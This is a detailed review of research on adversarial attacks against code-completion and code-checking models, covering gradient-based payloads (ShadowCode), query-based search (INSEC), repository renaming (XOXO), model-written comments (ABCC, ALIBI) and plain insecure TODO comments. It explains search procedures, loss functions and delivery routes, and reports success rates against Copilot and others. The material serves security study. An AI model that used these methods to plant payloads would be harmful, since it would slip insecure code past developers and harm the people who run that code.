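Yefet and colleagues came closest to controlling the code a model writes. In a second experiment, they attacked models that fill a blank in a C# program with one of its variables. By renaming an unrelated variable, they made one of these models choose the variable they wanted in 31% of cases, leaving a bug in a program that still compiled. But the model had at most five variables to choose from. Until 2024, attackers could make a model write whole lines of their choosing only by poisoning its training data. That year, two attacks, TPIA and INSEC (by Jenko and colleagues), used short payloads to make already trained models write insecure code.

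## How is a payload computed from a model's weights?

An attacker who has a model's weights can work out how each token of a payload affects the probability of the code they want, and swap tokens until that probability is high. Yefet and colleagues used the same idea to choose a single variable name that made code2vec mislabel a method. ShadowCode uses it to compute a short string that, when placed in a comment, makes a completion model write code the attacker has chosen. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024) first published the attack as *TAPI*, renamed it *TPIA* in a revision, and later called it ShadowCode.

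*TAPI* and *TPIA* use much the same search procedure but test it differently. *TAPI* used seven goals, all in Python, and four models, and counted an attack as successful whenever the core of the target code appeared in the output. *TPIA* used 31 cases in Python, Java and C/C++ and three models. To count as a success, the code also had to be in the right position.

### The goal and an imitation of the victim's file

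The attacker first chooses a target position that the victim's file is likely to contain, such as `colour =`, and the target code that should follow it, such as `dark_blue`. In *TAPI*, the target code included weak encryption, a test for odd numbers that detects even ones, an infinite loop, and a command that deletes files.

The attacker can't see the file the payload will end up in, so ShadowCode builds an imitation. The imitation begins with the imports and declarations that the target code needs to run, followed by unrelated code that serves as noise. It ends at the target position, so the next token the model predicts should be the first token of the target code. For the encryption goal, the imitation also defines a value that only other encryption modes would need, as a real file might if its developer had several modes to choose from.

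The noise keeps the payload from depending on one particular file. With a single imitation, the search could find tokens that work only next to that exact code. Yang and colleagues therefore made several imitations for each goal, each with different noise, and searched for one payload that worked across them. In *TAPI*, the noise came from the first five problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises. These problems are a narrow sample of real software. The researchers think that more complex surrounding code weakens the attack, and that an attacker would need a longer payload or a wider search to compensate.

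### How the search chooses tokens

The search needs a number that shows how close a payload is to working. ShadowCode uses the loss

*L* = Σᵢ log(1 − *p*(*t*ᵢ))

where *t*ᵢ is the *i*th token of the target code. The probability *p*(*t*ᵢ) is the one the model gives to that token after reading the imitation file, the payload and the earlier tokens of the target code. Each term is 0 if the model considers the token impossible, and falls without limit as *p* approaches 1, so a lower loss should mean a better payload. Nothing in the formula rewards a payload for being readable, which is why the result often isn't.

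Testing every possible replacement for every token would take too long, since the vocabulary of CodeGemma, one of the target models, has 256,000 tokens. The gradient provides a shortlist. A model represents each token as a vector, and the gradient ∇*L* shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each number of that vector. If the current token has the vector *x* and a candidate has the vector *e*′, then

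change in *L* ≈ (*e*′ − *x*)ᵀ ∇*L*

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient, and a multiplication then gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing one token with another is a large one. The search therefore uses it only to rank the candidates, and then runs the model on the best of them:

1. Fill the payload with random tokens.
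2. Take one position in the payload, compute the gradient there, and list the *k* candidates with the lowest estimates.
3. Put each candidate into the payload in turn, run the model, and keep the new token if the loss falls.
4. Move to the next position, and return to the start after the last one.
5. Stop when a whole cycle changes nothing, or after 50 cycles.

Yefet and colleagues' attack tried only the top-ranked name at each step. ShadowCode checks hundreds of candidates, so it depends less on the accuracy of the estimate. Its search is still greedy, meaning it accepts a change only if the loss falls immediately, so it can get stuck at a payload that no single swap improves, even if changing two tokens together would. Yang and colleagues report that the choice of random starting tokens made little difference to the result, which suggests that getting stuck was not a serious problem in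 their tests.

*TAPI* used a *k* of 800, so one cycle for a ten-token payload checks 8,000 candidates. Trying the whole vocabulary at each position would mean checking 2.56 million. Computing one payload took three to five hours on a single workstation graphics card. *TPIA* lowered the default *k* to 400, although a larger *k* gave better payloads in its tests.

The procedure is closely related to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to make chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. ShadowCode adds the imitation files and makes two changes to the search, one to the loss and one to the payload.

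### Why the first tokens need extra weight

Yang and colleagues noticed that a computed payload could have a much lower loss than a handwritten one and still fail where the handwritten one worked. The `dark_blue` example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's tokenizer splits the target code into `dark` and `_blue`, and compare three possible payloads:

| Payload | Probability of `dark` | Probability of `_blue` after `dark` | Loss *L* | Chance of `dark_blue` |
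|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | −2.12 | 42% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.99 | −4.66 | 5% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.88 | −2.34 | 18% |

Payload B has by far the lowest loss but the smallest chance of success. With B in the file, the model nearly always begins with a token other than `dark`, such as `light`, so its near certainty about what follows `dark` rarely matters. The low loss is misleading because each token's probability is calculated as if the model had already written the earlier target tokens.

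ShadowCode's formula makes the problem worse because it gives the largest rewards for tokens that are already almost certain. Raising the probability of `_blue` from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers *L* by 0.69, while raising `dark` from 0.05 to 0.50 lowers it by only 0.64. The usual loss for training language models, −Σ log *p*, also assumes that the earlier tokens are correct. But it equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole target, so it would rank the payloads correctly, with 0.87 for A, 1.74 for C and 3.01 for B.

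Yang and colleagues correct for this by counting the first one or two target tokens again, a step they call forward reasoning enhancement. If only the first token gets the extra weight, the loss for a two-token target becomes

*L*′ = [2 log(1 − *p*₁) + log(1 − *p*₂)] / 2

Payload A now scores −1.52 and beats C, which scores −1.28, but payload B still beats both at −2.35. For A to beat B, the first token would need almost four times the weight of the second. The correction reduces the distortion in this example but doesn't remove it.

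The extra weight seems to help a great deal in practice. The researchers tested it on the command that deletes files, a difficult goal because the command is unrelated to the surrounding code. Without the extra weight, the success rate stayed below 20%, even for payloads with a lower loss than the ones that worked. They tested only this goal, and the effect might be smaller for an easier one.

### Keywords

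A few unreadable tokens have to convey both where the model should act and what it should write. ShadowCode makes this easier by having the attacker choose one or two keywords of the payload in advance, such as the name of the function at the target position, so the search fills in only the remaining tokens.

Yang and colleagues also considered starting the search from a complete handwritten instruction, but that saved no tokens, left the suspicious words in place and took more rounds of optimisation. Keywords are a compromise because they carry part of the instruction in few tokens. The attacker currently finds good keywords by trying a list of options, which the researchers consider a weakness of the method.

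Payloads with two keywords could succeed more than 95% of the time. With one keyword, the success rate was about ten percentage points lower, and with none it was hard to get above 80%, even when the search checked 600 candidates per position. For the deletion command, removing both the keywords and the extra weight on the first tokens reduced success to 0%.

The keywords are supposed to be harmless words that don't reveal the attacker's purpose. Some in *TAPI* nearly reveal it, because they name the weak encryption mode or part of the command that deletes files. A payload with such a keyword is partly a plain hint, which the optimised tokens make more effective. It may be easier for a reviewer to understand than a string of random-looking tokens, and a simple search for dangerous commands in comments might find it.

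### How well it worked on open models

The main evaluation used 12-token payloads on more than 14,000 test items. The targets were CodeGemma-2b (two billion parameters), CodeGemma-7b (seven billion) and CodeGeeX2-6b (six billion). The table gives the range of average success rates across the three models.

| Text added to the file | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8–15% |
| Short handwritten text | 11–26% |
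| Payload from GCG, adapted to code | 42–45% |
| Payload from ShadowCode | 82–87% |

The adapted version of GCG also searches with gradients, so gradients alone don't explain ShadowCode's results. The rest of the gain probably comes from what ShadowCode adds, although the comparison doesn't show how much each addition contributes.

Handwritten payloads can work, despite the result in the second row. That text had to be short, and a dozen tokens leave little room for an instruction in ordinary language. For *TAPI*, the researchers also wrote longer comments by hand, modelled on earlier demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues (2023), and these had very high success rates when the surrounding code was simple. The main advantages of the computed payloads were that they needed 53.1% fewer tokens on average and were more reliable when the researchers added unrelated code.

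Success also varied by language, which the averages don't show. Python was the easiest target, with success rates as high as 97.9%. C/C++ had more goals that worked consistently than Java, but also more with very low success. An attacker who needs only one dependable exploit would care about the best cases, while one who wants a particular weakness would need the success rate for that weakness. All these tests put the payload in a comment, but strings in assignments and output statements also worked, at somewhat lower rates.

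### Transfer to CodeGeeX and Copilot

Yang and colleagues then tested two commercial completion tools with payloads they had computed from the weights of CodeGeeX2-6b. They inserted the payloads into projects in Visual Studio Code and checked the suggestions for 620 items in total by hand.

| Product | Python | C/C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGeeX | 93.3% | 80.4% | 71.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 90.4% | 67.7% | 74.4% |

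The conclusion of *TPIA* reports a success rate of over 90% on the commercial tools "in all threat cases", but only the Python results are that high. The paper's discussion of CodeGeeX also swaps the Python and C/C++ figures, so readers who rely on the text may think C/C++ was the easier target.

CodeGeeX and Copilot test different degrees of transfer. CodeGeeX runs on a model from the same family as the one the researchers used, but its makers don't disclose which of at least four versions it is. An attacker might be able to guess the family by using the product. The success rate for Java was about nine percentage points lower on CodeGeeX than on the open model. Copilot is a harder test because Yang and colleagues assumed no knowledge of its model, which they describe as OpenAI's Codex.

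If the researchers divided the 620 items evenly between the two products and three languages, each figure comes from about 100 completions. Small differences, such as Copilot's slightly higher rate for Java, could then be due to chance. The published table also doesn't include results for the two products when no payload is present. The open models' rates of 8% to 15% give a rough idea of this baseline, but Copilot's could be different.

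In one of the successful attacks, the payload was in a comment inside a helper function in another file. When the developer's code called that function, Copilot suggested adding, immediately after the call, a command to delete files.

The keywords may partly explain why a string computed for one model can work on another. The payload in this example consists largely of fragments of the function name and the target command, and any model trained on public code will have learned what usually appears alongside such fragments. A payload that depended on one model's response to rare tokens would be less likely to transfer. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how well payloads without keywords work on the commercial tools, which would have tested this explanation.

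### One payload for many requests

In a completion tool, the attacker can aim at a fixed target position. An assistant that answers questions is harder to plan for, because the attacker doesn't know how the developer will phrase the request or how the assistant will combine it with the material it retrieves. HACKODE, an attack published in April 2025, deals with this by computing a payload that works across different user queries and prompt templates, which are the fixed text into which an assistant inserts the question and any references. The attacker places the payload in outside material that the assistant may consult, such as a code example. The example can be correct, so a developer who runs it will find nothing wrong.

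HACKODE aims to make the model's own answer insecure, with flaws such as a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of its allocated memory, or an incomplete check on user input. It succeeded in 84.29% of trials across two general language models and two code models, and in 75.92% on a real application. These rates can't be compared directly with ShadowCode's similar rates because the tasks and targets differ too much.

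The usual way to make one payload work in many contexts is to average the attacker's score over a sample of them. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, do this with GCG to attack models that check code for weaknesses. For a string σ and *m* sample functions *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ, they maximise

*J*(σ) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ [log *p*(benign | *x*ⱼ, σ) − log *p*(vulnerable | *x*ⱼ, σ)]

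Each sample function has a real weakness, and the score rises as the model becomes more likely to call the function benign. A token that raises the score for one function but lowers it equally for another doesn't change the average, so the search favours tokens that help with most of the functions. Sun and colleagues used only ten functions in the search, then tested the same string on 5,000. They also limited the characters that the search could use in a comment. Otherwise it might have produced the sequence that ends a comment in C, and the compiler would have treated the rest of the string as code.

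The attacker's target here is a choice between two labels, which avoids most of the trouble that ShadowCode has with long targets. The choice of sample functions still affects the success rate. Sun and colleagues took one attack, which used computed variable names instead of comments, and repeated it with three different samples. Against Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, the average success rate was 31.1%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 percentage points. The attack worked with every sample, but a single run could have given a misleading estimate of its success rate.

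### Evidence from newer models

The models in the ShadowCode tests are now old. CodeGeeX2 came out in 2023 and CodeGemma in 2024, and both are far smaller than the models behind leading coding assistants in late 2026. Copilot has also changed its models since the transfer test. There appears to be no published replication of ShadowCode or HACKODE on models released in 2026. In 2026, Munir and colleagues tested ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, but only with plain comments.

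The nearest recent evidence is the work of Sun and colleagues, published in February 2026, though their targets judge code and do not write it. They computed strings on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open code model, and tried them on other models without changes. The success rate is the share of correctly detected weaknesses that the target no longer reported once the string was in a comment:

| Target | Success rate |
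|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 91.5% |
| CodeAstra | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.3% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 4.0% |

Random tokens of the same length succeeded in 13.2% of cases, compared with 91.5% for the optimised string under the same conditions. This shows that the effect comes mostly from the optimisation rather than from clutter in the file. Zhang and colleagues' earlier transfer study did not include this comparison.

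GPT-5-mini, which dates from August 2025, was the most recent target and resisted well. Sun and colleagues tested whether the model used to compute the strings was too weak. Computing variable names on the larger Qwen model raised the success rate against GPT-5-mini only from 10.6% to 13.4%. Another possible reason is that GPT-5-mini tends to report vulnerabilities. It flagged 54% of harmless functions, and a detector that flags so much code may be harder to trick into missing a real vulnerability. This can't be the whole explanation, since CodeAstra flagged 70% of harmless functions and was still easy to fool. One resistant model is too little evidence to say that newer models are safer, particularly when the task is to write code.

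A model can resist a payload computed on another model and still be vulnerable to one computed on its own weights. When Sun and colleagues computed the comment string on StarCoder2 itself, the success rate against that model rose from 4.0% to 69.6%. But using the target's own weights doesn't guarantee a better payload. For Llama 3.1, the same change lowered the rate from 64.5% to 42.0%. The researchers suspect that a search on the target can settle on a poor solution that a search on another model avoids.

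Computing a payload on a large model also takes longer. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Sun and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one high-end H100 processor for each kind of insertion. Variable names computed on that model fooled it 92.6% of the time, compared with 26.9% for names from the 14-billion-parameter version and 6% to 7% for names from much smaller models. An attacker who can't get the target's weights may therefore do much better with a large substitute than a small one.

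*Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) describes an attack on models that analyse code, in which a language model finds changes to the code that mislead the target. The paper rules out gradient-based optimisation, arguing that modern language models are large and don't expose their gradients. This is true of a direct attack on a closed commercial model, but the results on Copilot and GPT-4o show that an attacker can sometimes compute a payload on another model and transfer it. The objection doesn't apply to open models, because anyone with enough computing power can calculate their gradients.

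## How is a payload found by querying the model alone?

ShadowCode needs the weights of the target or of a similar model. An attacker without any weights can still insert a comment into a request, ask the target for many completions, and count how many are insecure. INSEC, a black-box attack, compares payloads using only this count. Jenko, He and colleagues first described it in *Practical Attacks against Black-box Code Completion Engines* (2024) and presented a version with more models at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025.

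### What the attacker controls

INSEC's attacker controls the text that reaches the completion engine. The attacker adds a function *f* that changes the prefix *p* and the suffix *s* on their way to the engine *G*, so the developer is really using

*G*ₐ(*p*, *s*) = *G*(*f*(*p*, *s*))

The function works in the background, inserting the same short comment into every request. The comment never has to appear in the developer's file, so a reviewer of that file can find only the insecure code the developer accepted.

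Besides the plug-in that alters Copilot, Jenko and colleagues suggest intercepting requests in transit, or offering a service that changes requests before passing them to a commercial model. For ethical reasons, they did not try the attack on real users.

An attacker in this position could edit the model's answers instead of the requests. Jenko and colleagues set this option aside because adding weaknesses to finished code is difficult and costly, and could make the tool slower or less useful. Their argument is stronger for subtle weaknesses than for the ones they tested, where the secure and insecure versions differ by only a few tokens. For example, a simple script could replace the name of a strong hash function with that of a weak one.

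A new search for every request would noticeably slow the tool, so INSEC searches once, in advance, for a comment that works in files the attacker has never seen.

### How the search works

INSEC is a simple evolutionary search. It makes random changes to a pool of comments and keeps the ones that score best. For one type of weakness, the steps are:

1. Write several starting comments, score them, and keep the best 20.
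2. Copy each comment, split the copy into tokens, and replace one or more of them with random tokens.
3. Score each new comment by inserting it into a set of training tasks and measuring the share of completions that are insecure.
4. Keep the best 20 of the old and new comments together.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, test the remaining comments on a separate set of tasks and choose the best.

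ShadowCode uses gradients to shortlist promising tokens, but INSEC has to try random changes to the comment. Most of these changes probably do nothing or make the comment less effective, and the scoring step filters them out.

The scores are noisy because each comes from only 64 completions, 16 for each of the four training tasks used per weakness. For a comment with a true vulnerability rate of 50%, chance alone would give the score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 64), or about six percentage points. A comment can therefore rank above a better one by luck. Keeping 20 comments reduces the harm from such mistakes, and the final test helps to remove comments that suit only the training tasks.

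When the number of queries is fixed, a larger pool means each comment goes through fewer rounds of improvement. Jenko and colleagues tried pools of 1 to 160 comments on StarCoder-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, and a pool of 20 gave the highest vulnerability rate.

The attacker also needs a tokenizer to split text into tokens, but vendors of commercial tools don't reveal theirs. INSEC uses the tokenizer of CodeQwen, an open code model. On StarCoder-3B, this gave a vulnerability rate of 73%, against 72% with the model's own tokenizer. The rate was 66% with the tokenizer of GPT-2, a general language model, and 57% when the search changed single characters instead of tokens. A code tokenizer probably helps because it stores common pieces of code as single tokens, so one random change can insert a meaningful piece.

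Temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, also affects the search. INSEC found working payloads at every temperature the researchers tried, but did best between 0.2 and 0.4. At lower temperatures, the completions vary too little to show which changes help, and at higher ones, random variation hides small improvements. Copilot doesn't let users change the temperature, so the search has to work there even if the setting is a poor one.

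### What the starting text contributes

INSEC starts from five kinds of text:

- a note that the code contains a vulnerability to fix
- a short direction to use tokens from the insecure version, or to avoid tokens from the secure one
- a false sign that the program has already sanitised its input
- a comment that the target itself writes when shown insecure code
- random tokens

To write the directions about tokens, an attacker needs some knowledge of the weakness. In a database query, for example, a few characters determine whether the program passes the user's input separately, which is safe, or joins it to the query text, which is unsafe. An attacker who knows this can name those characters in the comment.

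To separate the effects of the starting text and the search, Jenko and colleagues tested each without the other on StarCoder-3B. The best of the prepared comments, without further search, gave a vulnerability rate of 50%. Searching from random tokens gave 49%, and combining the two gave 73%. Each therefore helps on its own, but they work better together. The attack chooses its final comment using these same tasks, so all three figures may be slightly too high.

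Results vary widely between weaknesses, which isn't visible in the averages. In one of the researchers' examples, a program that generates encryption keys, a comment telling CodeLlama-7B to use an outdated key length made it write insecure code every time, so the search had nothing to improve and returned the comment unchanged.

On a task about serving files from a web application, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct had a vulnerability rate of 65% when a comment named an unsafe function. The search kept the function's name and replaced the rest of the comment with characters with no obvious meaning, which raised the rate to 96%.

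The last example was a C/C++ program that reserved too little memory for a string. No starting comment got StarCoder-3B above 14%, but the search reached 63% starting from a random comment. That comment was not the best in the initial pool, so a search that kept only the best one would have discarded it.

Overall, directions about tokens led to half of the final payloads for StarCoder-3B and 56% of those for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. Random text led to a quarter of StarCoder-3B's payloads but none of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's.

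### How often it produced insecure code

Jenko and colleagues tested 16 types of weakness in Python, C/C++, JavaScript, Ruby and Go, with 12 completion tasks for each type. They took tasks from an earlier dataset and from GitHub, and had GPT-4 write more where those sources fell short. For each type, they used four tasks in the search, four to choose the final comment, and four for testing.

CodeQL checked 6,400 completions for each engine, but these came from only 64 test tasks, with 100 completions per task. The results for any single weakness depend on just four tasks.

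| Engine | Vulnerability rate without attack | Vulnerability rate with INSEC | Correctness kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3B | 14% | 74% | 78% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 24% | 76% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | 17% | 73% | almost all |
| GitHub Copilot | 16% | 67% | almost all |

The vulnerability rate rose by 51 to 60 percentage points. The last column compares how often an engine's first completion passed a set of tests with and without the payload. For example, an engine that solved 50% of the tasks normally and 39% under attack would have kept 78% of its correctness. No engine lost more than 22% of its correctness.

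The researchers measured correctness on separate tasks, made by removing one line from each HumanEval exercise and translating the exercises into the other languages. The results show that the payload does little harm to correctness in code unrelated to security. They don't directly show that the insecure completions work, although the attack succeeds only if a developer accepts one.

HumanEval exercises are also short and self-contained, so Jenko and colleagues ran another check on 333 tasks from real repositories, comparing each completion with the line the original programmer had written. Under attack, the similarity scores fell by 8.1% on average and by at most 16.2%.

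Results varied widely between types of weakness. Under attack, CodeLlama-7B wrote insecure code more than 90% of the time for six of the 16 types, but only 10% of the time for miscalculated memory sizes and 26% for one kind of database injection. For three types, the model wrote insecure code at least 84% of the time even without the attack, which left little room for an increase. For the other 13, the average rose from about 8% to 72%. The loss of correctness also varied, from close to zero for some payloads to 25% or more for others.

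Each of these weaknesses depends on a few tokens. Jenko and colleagues did not test whether a short comment could cause a more complex weakness, such as a missing permission check that involves several functions.

### Cost, transfer and combined payloads

The most expensive search on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct used 2.1 million input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens. This cost $5.80 for one type of weakness at the prices of the time, so payloads for all 16 types would have cost at most about $93. An open model needed around six hours on a rented graphics processor, which the researchers estimate would cost $6 to $12. The upper end of that range is slightly above the paper's abstract, which gives the cost of an attack as below $10.

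An attacker can avoid querying the target at all by searching on another model. Jenko and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct:

| Payload in the request | Vulnerability rate of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Made for StarCoder-3B | 55% |
| Made for CodeLlama-7B | 59% |
| Made for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | 73% |

The rate without a payload is higher here than the 17% in the main results, probably because the researchers used different tasks. The borrowed payloads produced about two thirds and almost three quarters of the increase produced by the target's own payload. Borrowing a payload helps an attacker whose target limits the number of requests. It would also get around one of the researchers' proposed defences, in which the provider cuts off users who seem to be searching for a payload.

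A payload for one weakness is of limited use if the attacker can't predict what the developer will write. Jenko and colleagues therefore put several finished payloads into the same request, each on its own line, without further search. With four payloads, both the vulnerability rate and correctness remained high. With all 16, the vulnerability rate was still almost twice that of the unattacked engine, but the longer insertion reduced correctness more. Someone would also notice 16 strange lines in a source file, though not in a hidden request.

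### Would the comment work in a repository?

INSEC's results don't directly apply to a comment planted in a shared file. The plug-in places its comment above whatever line the developer is completing, because the researchers found that other positions gave a worse trade-off between making the code insecure and keeping it working. An attacker who commits the comment to a repository has to choose its position in advance, and the developer may be working much further down the file or in another file.

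INSEC's payloads also differ in visibility, since a reviewer could easily notice their mixed scripts. The search doesn't depend on mixed scripts, though. When Jenko and colleagues limited it to ASCII (basic Latin letters, digits and common symbols), GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's vulnerability rate was 73.1%, compared with 72.5% without the limit. An ASCII-only comment would pass a check for unusual characters but could still look like nonsense to a person. The researchers withheld the final payloads for ethical reasons, so outsiders can't judge how odd they look.

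The search selects for comments that work in unfamiliar files, which helps the attacker. Jenko and colleagues mention supply-chain attacks as a possible route, but they measured the attack only on requests they had altered themselves.

Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *XOXO*, studied a black-box attack delivered through a repository. The attacker is a contributor who renames variables or functions in shared code. An assistant later adds that code to the context of another developer's request. In one demonstration, renaming a single variable made Copilot suggest a database query that was open to injection. The attack still worked after the researchers moved the variable to a different file. They reported it to GitHub, which appears to have fixed that case.

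The *XOXO* search tries individual renamings and records the model's confidence in its answer after each one. It then combines the renamings that lowered confidence most, because low-confidence answers are more often wrong. Measuring confidence requires token probabilities, which OpenAI provided for GPT 4.1 but Anthropic didn't provide for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, so the attack on Claude tried renamings without this guidance.

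Štorek and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the new code passed every functional test and failed a security test. This is stricter than INSEC's measure, which doesn't test whether an insecure completion works. On a small dataset, they succeeded on 50% of the tasks that GPT 4.1 had originally solved correctly and securely, and on 40% of the tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had. Each attack took more than 4,000 queries on average and targeted only one task, whereas INSEC reuses its comment in every request.

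These results show that a black-box search can find harmless-looking changes to shared code that affect what a model writes elsewhere. They are only indirect evidence about comments, because *XOXO* renames live code. In the main tests, the prompt also told the model to follow the naming conventions in the surrounding examples, which may have increased their influence. ShadowCode's attack on Copilot through a comment in a helper file is closer to a planted comment, but the attackers computed that payload from a model's weights.

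### Having a language model write the comment

Random changes produce text inefficiently, and the results are hard to read. An attacker can instead ask a language model for a comment that suits the insecure code. Zhao and Geng (2025) call their version of this approach ABCC in *A Simple Adversarial Attack against Code Completion Engines*. Their attacker is almost the same as INSEC's and also adds a comment to the request, above the line to be completed.

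ABCC first has a language model write a vulnerable solution to the task. A model then fills a gap above the insecure line with a short comment about the code that follows. The attacker removes the insecure line, keeps the comment, and has the completion engine fill in the missing code. INSEC uses nearly the same method for one of its five kinds of starting text, but then improves the comment through its search.

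In the clearest example, a C program has to copy a short message into a buffer. A comment describes the copy in neutral terms but specifies the size of the pointer to the message instead of the length of the message. The engine uses the correct length when the comment is absent, but follows the comment and uses the wrong size when it is present. A reviewer would need to know C well to notice the error in the comment.

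Zhao and Geng tested ABCC on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct with 12 types of weakness in two languages. The share of vulnerable completions rose from 18% to 68%, an increase of 50 percentage points, which is similar to INSEC's 56-point increase on the same model. They also report an absolute increase of 277.7%, but this is the relative increase, (68 − 18) / 18.

The similarity doesn't show that a model-written comment works as well as an optimised one, because the two studies used different tasks and different judges. Zhao and Geng relied mainly on language models to judge whether code was vulnerable, which can be unreliable. In their second example, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct found no obvious problem in the completion, while GPT-4 listed several. GPT-4 also found problems in the completion without the attack, so the example doesn't show that the comment made any difference.

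The instructions to the engine may also have inflated the result. The published prompt requires the missing code to be closely related to the comment above it, and an ordinary completion tool would not necessarily have this requirement. Zhao and Geng say that functional correctness did not decline significantly, but give no figures. They also say in one place that ABCC works on Copilot, but in another they leave Copilot to future research.

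Each ABCC comment fits one piece of code. This suits an attacker who knows which function the developer is about to write, but a plug-in that adds the same comment to every request needs a more general payload, such as INSEC's.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) also uses a language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite comments and docstrings in order to test methods that are supposed to make models write safer code. Some rewrites add reassuring remarks about security, and others reduce the documentation to a single vague question.

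*ALIBI* (2026) combines model-written comments with a feedback loop. Its attacker is a coding agent that adds a vulnerability to a program and writes comments to hide it from a model that checks for such flaws. The attack then uses the checker's reasoning to rewrite the comments. INSEC also uses feedback, in the form of vulnerability rates, but its changes are random rather than reasoned. On 125 real cases in which a program could try to use a missing object, ALIBI succeeded more than 90% of the time against every checker. The revisions increased its success, which suggests that feedback helps even when the first comment is already fluent. However, the checkers only judge code, and models that write it may respond differently.

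### Are stronger models more exposed?

Jenko and colleagues suggest that future, more capable models may be even more vulnerable to attacks like INSEC. They base this on how well the better engines preserved correctness, including three sizes of StarCoder2, a newer family of open models. The figures from Jenko and colleagues are:

| StarCoder2 model | Vulnerability rate with INSEC | Correctness kept |
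|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 62% | 84% |
| 7 billion parameters | 67% | 88% |
| 15 billion parameters | 73% | 93% |

Within the StarCoder2 family, the larger models wrote insecure code more often under attack and also kept more of their correctness. The pattern for insecure code doesn't hold across all the engines, since the original StarCoder-3B produced it at a rate of 74%, about the same as the largest StarCoder2 model and higher than Copilot's 67%.

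The evidence is better for the narrower claim that an attack on a capable model is harder to notice. A model that can easily fill in one missing line of a HumanEval exercise can probably still do so when there is a strange comment above it. The developer then sees the tool working normally and has less reason to distrust its suggestions. This would make a successful attack more dangerous without making the model more likely to follow the payload.

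GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, StarCoder and CodeLlama date from 2023, and StarCoder2 from 2024, so a trend among them may not extend to today's leading models. ABCC provides no further evidence on this, because Zhao and Geng tested only GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct.

In the *XOXO* tests, larger models seemed harder to attack. The attack made the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Coder write working but insecure code in 55% of cases, compared with 23% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The difference was small for DeepSeek Coder, at 67% for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one. When the attacker only wanted to cause ordinary bugs, larger models in both families were more resistant.

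Reports on models that check code disagree as well. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), published in June, cites earlier work for the claim that leading models have become resilient to adversarial comments. A month later, *ALIBI* reported success rates of over 90%. This may be because *ALIBI* adapts its comments to the target. A model can ignore a fixed set of misleading comments and still fail against one revised in response to its answers. INSEC adapts in the same way, so a current model's resistance to ready-made payloads would be little evidence of how it would fare against a search run on that model. No published study appears to have run INSEC's search on a model from 2026.

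## Do plain, readable comments work without optimisation?

An attacker may not need gradients, queries or any search. Munir and colleagues wrote insecure goals in plain English in ordinary comments, and ten open models produced vulnerable code in 77.4% to 92.3% of the tasks with such a comment. On ordinary tasks the rate was 1.7% to 5.1%. Plain comments can clearly work, but this comparison probably exaggerates their effect, because the two sets of tasks differ in more than the comment.

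### An insecure goal in a TODO comment

Each of the 700 attack tasks is a small, unfinished request handler written with Flask, a Python framework for web applications. The handler receives input from a web user, and a comment in place of the missing code describes what to do with that input. The tasks cover ten classes of weakness, including SQL injection, where the input can change a database query, and path traversal, where it can reach files outside the intended folder. In the published example, the handler reads a program's name from the web request, and the comment describes code that runs this program as an operating-system command.

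The other 700 tasks were ordinary Python exercises with harmless comments. Four of the models were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and six were instruction-tuned. Each model completed every task once, in at most 500 tokens, which gave 14,000 completions.

StarCoderBase had the lowest rate under attack and Granite-4.0-H-Micro-Base, a small IBM model, had the highest. Between 86.2% and 91.0% of the vulnerable completions had a weakness of high or critical severity. Any weakness of medium severity or above counted, so the results don't show how precisely an attacker can choose the flaw.

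One of the five detectors uses handwritten patterns to find insecure code, and those patterns might match what the comments requested. Munir and colleagues therefore recalculated the results without that detector. The rate under attack fell to between 62% and 79% for eight of the models, and to between 46% and 54% for StarCoderBase and CodeLlama-13B. These rates are still at least nine times the highest rate on ordinary tasks.

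### Are instruction-tuned models any safer?

The base models averaged 86.5% under attack and the tuned models 84.5%. An ordinary significance test can't show that two groups are alike, because a small sample often gives no significant difference even when a real one exists. Munir and colleagues used an equivalence test instead. They decided in advance that a difference of less than ten percentage points would be too small to matter, and then tried to reject two hypotheses:

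- The base models' average is at least ten points higher than the tuned models' average.
- The base models' average is at least ten points lower.

Rejecting both null hypotheses at the 5% level means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10 points. The interval ran from −5.5 to +9.5, so the groups passed the equivalence test. They would have failed with a margin of five points.

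The result is weaker than the word "equivalent" suggests. The test treats each model as one observation, so it compares four numbers with six, and its interval is consistent with tuned models being more than nine points safer on average. Excluding StarCoderBase alone would bring the base models' average to 89.5% and widen the difference between the groups from two points to five.

The three matched pairs give a closer comparison, because both models in a pair had the same initial training:

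| Pair | Base model | Tuned model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 87.7% | 85.0% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.4% | 84.7% | 3.7 |
| Granite 4.0 | 92.3% | 84.1% | 8.1 |

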